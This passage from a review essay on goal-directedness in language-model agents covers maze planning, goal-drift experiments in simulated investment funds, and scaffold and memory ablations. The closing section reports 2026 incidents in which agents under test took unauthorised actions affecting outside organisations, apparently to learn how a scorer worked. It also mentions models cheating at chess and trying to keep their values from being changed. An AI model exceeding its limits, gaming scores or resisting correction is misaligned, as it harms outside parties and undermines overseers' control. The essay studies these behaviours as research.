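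The model did much worse when it could see only the part of the maze that it had already explored. It retraced its steps and walked towards dead ends it knew about, as did the much stronger GPT-5.1. The models' written reasoning dealt almost entirely with the next step and hardly ever with what they had already tried. An agent in an unfamiliar environment needs to learn from its failures, so this result is evidence against the view that language models are already good general planners. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the models did badly because they hadn't trained on similar problems.

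### Keeping to a goal

An agent that reasons well towards a goal may still stray from it during a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, called this *goal drift* and measured it in a simulated investment fund. The prompt told a language model to pursue either profit or low carbon emissions, and no investment served both. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal, such as complaints from investors, but no instruction to change course. If the model put 80 per cent of its budget into stocks that served its goal without this pressure and 60 per cent with it, its drift score was 0.2.

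All four models drifted. When their assigned goal was profit, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two models usually considered more capable, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted the most. Adding a few sentences to the prompt to say that profit was the only goal greatly reduced the drift, which is another case of a small change in wording strongly affecting how well a model kept to its goal.

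In a second experiment, the models had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to their main goal of low emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the change in 240 runs, some of which had a first phase of more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. In general, the models were worse at selling stocks they already had than at choosing new ones.

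To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so the models weren't just losing track of an instruction far back in the text. When they instead kept the messages to the model and replaced its replies with random strings, drift grew. This suggests that models tend to copy what they appear to have done before, though most of the correlations behind this result were not statistically significant.

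If copying is the explanation, it also explains some of the models' apparent steadiness. A model that buys low-emission stocks in the first quarter can pass the first experiment by repeating that choice 29 more times. Soares's argument was about returning to a target after something goes wrong, and only the second experiment required the models to abandon a pattern to serve their goal.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the first experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. Apart from small fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted in 30 quarters, although GPT-4o mini still did. This is some evidence that models have become better at sticking to an assigned goal as they have become more capable, at least in this simulation.

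But the improvement was fragile. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted from its assigned goal, several continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a harder version, which combined the takeover with a planned change of goal after 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 did so consistently. Most of the others correctly identified the current goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept stocks they should have sold.

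Drift from an assigned goal can also be a sign of another goal. Arike and colleagues found that messages caused the most drift when they appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, which developers train models to be. Menon and colleagues simulated an emergency department in which the prompt told the model to put insured patients first, but the model was pressured to treat the sickest first. Most newer models followed the prompt. A model that treated the sickest first would get a bad drift score, but it might be pursuing a goal it had learned in training. This illustrates the problem Rajcic and Søgaard raised, that the same behaviour can count for or against goal-directedness depending on which goal the observer has in mind.

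### Where the goal is held

The most direct way to find out where an agent holds its goal is to change the goal in one place only. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the original prompt to ask for low emissions, without telling the model about the change.

The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, apparently taking their goal from the prompt each time they acted. Qwen3-235B kept pursuing profit, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it answered without extended reasoning.

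The simplest explanation for Qwen3-235B's behavior is that it continued whatever the record showed. This would explain why it kept pursuing profit after the change in this experiment, and why it abandoned profit when it took over from GPT-4o mini, although its prompt still asked for profit. A desire for profit would explain only the first result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it could reason first, which also suggests that it had been following a pattern rather than defending a goal.

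An agent's scaffold may also hold part of the goal, by storing plans or repeating instructions. Researchers test this with *ablations*, in which they remove one component and see what changes. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes an assistant that stores its intentions until the time comes to act on them. In one ablation, the software discarded all pending intentions whenever a new event arrived. The assistant's score, which counts both missed and unwanted actions, fell by only about 2 points, so it could evidently work out most of what it should do from its other information. With the smaller of two Claude models, replacing the evidence for each intention with whatever was most recent lowered the score by more than 8 points.

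*Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (2026) tested agents on simulated household chores. Removing the record of which stage the agent had reached lowered its success rate by 4.5 percentage points and raised the average number of steps from 14.6 to 20.3. The agent usually still worked toward the assigned result, but less directly. Of the additions tested, a written breakdown of the chore into stages helped most. Agents given complete records of earlier successes did worse than agents given no memory.

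Memory helped more in *BrainMem* (2026), where three kinds of memory together raised a simulated robot's success rate from 64 to 76 per cent. For instance, the robot with memory remembered to put an object in the sink before turning on the tap. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on long tasks with and without a memory scaffold, and none did better with it. Six did worse, including Kimi K2.5, whose score fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The harm fell mainly on mid-ability models, which the paper describes as able to use a notebook but not to handle the extra work of keeping one.

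These results are easier to reconcile if the effect of a reminder depends on when the agent receives it. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a second language model kept a record of the task and decided when to remind the first. This worked better than reminding the first model at every step or showing it the whole record all the time. The reminders helped when they repeated information that the agent had already seen but was no longer using. Information about a goal can therefore be available to a model without affecting what it does next, as happened with the models that could name the right goal but didn't sell their old stocks.

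None of these ablations removed the task itself, so they show where an agent keeps its intermediate plans but not where it gets its final goal. The drift experiments suggest that newer models are better at keeping to a goal, but that goal still comes mostly from text that somebody else can rewrite. A model can become very good at pursuing whatever it is asked to pursue without acquiring a goal that people can't replace, which is close to the distinction Christiano drew in reply to Soares.

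All of this concerns goals given in prompts. Arike and colleagues did not study goals that a model acquires in training, though they cite experiments in which models, without being told to, tried to keep their values from being changed. Goals acquired in training would worry people more, and a test that measures only obedience to a prompt would either miss them or record them as drift.

### When agents exceed their instructions

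In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test had taken unauthorised actions that affected outside organisations. METR investigated one of the OpenAI cases and reported in August that the agents seemed motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers.

These incidents are much stronger evidence of behavioural goal-directedness than anything Hadshar had in 2023. The agents kept working towards something in a complicated environment where nobody had planned their steps, though it is harder to say what that something was.

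The incidents could show that the agents persisted at the assigned task and treated the limits on their work as another obstacle, much as Soares predicted. But the developers also wanted the agents to stay within those limits, so the agents must have been pursuing something narrower than the intended task, such as a high score. METR's account fits this explanation well, because knowing how a scorer works is mainly useful to an agent that expects a score.

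The behavior could also be a trained habit, as could the cheating by the models that played chess. Learning how the scoring works often earns a model more reward in training, so a model may try to learn this whether or not it would help with the task at hand. The agents' own explanations can't rule out such a habit.

The evidence is weaker for a lasting goal, meaning one that the agents would bring to unrelated tasks. The facts in METR's account can be explained without any aim beyond the evaluation. They are also consistent with a lasting goal, since an agent might seek a high score as a means to it, for example because it expected developers to release the models that did best.

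Further experiments could help separate these explanations. If similar agents looked for a scorer in tasks that obviously had none, that would favour habit as the explanation. If they stopped as soon as somebody cancelled the task, their goal was probably tied to the assignment. The best evidence of a goal that outlasts its task would be an agent that kept going after the cancellation and found new ways to do so when the old ones stopped working.

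A model whose goal ends with its task can still do a lot of damage before then, and the tasks are getting longer. If its only goal is to finish its current assignment, it has little reason to gather resources when the assignment is to fix one software bug, but when the assignment is to run a business for five years, it has many of the same reasons to gather them as an agent with a goal of its own.
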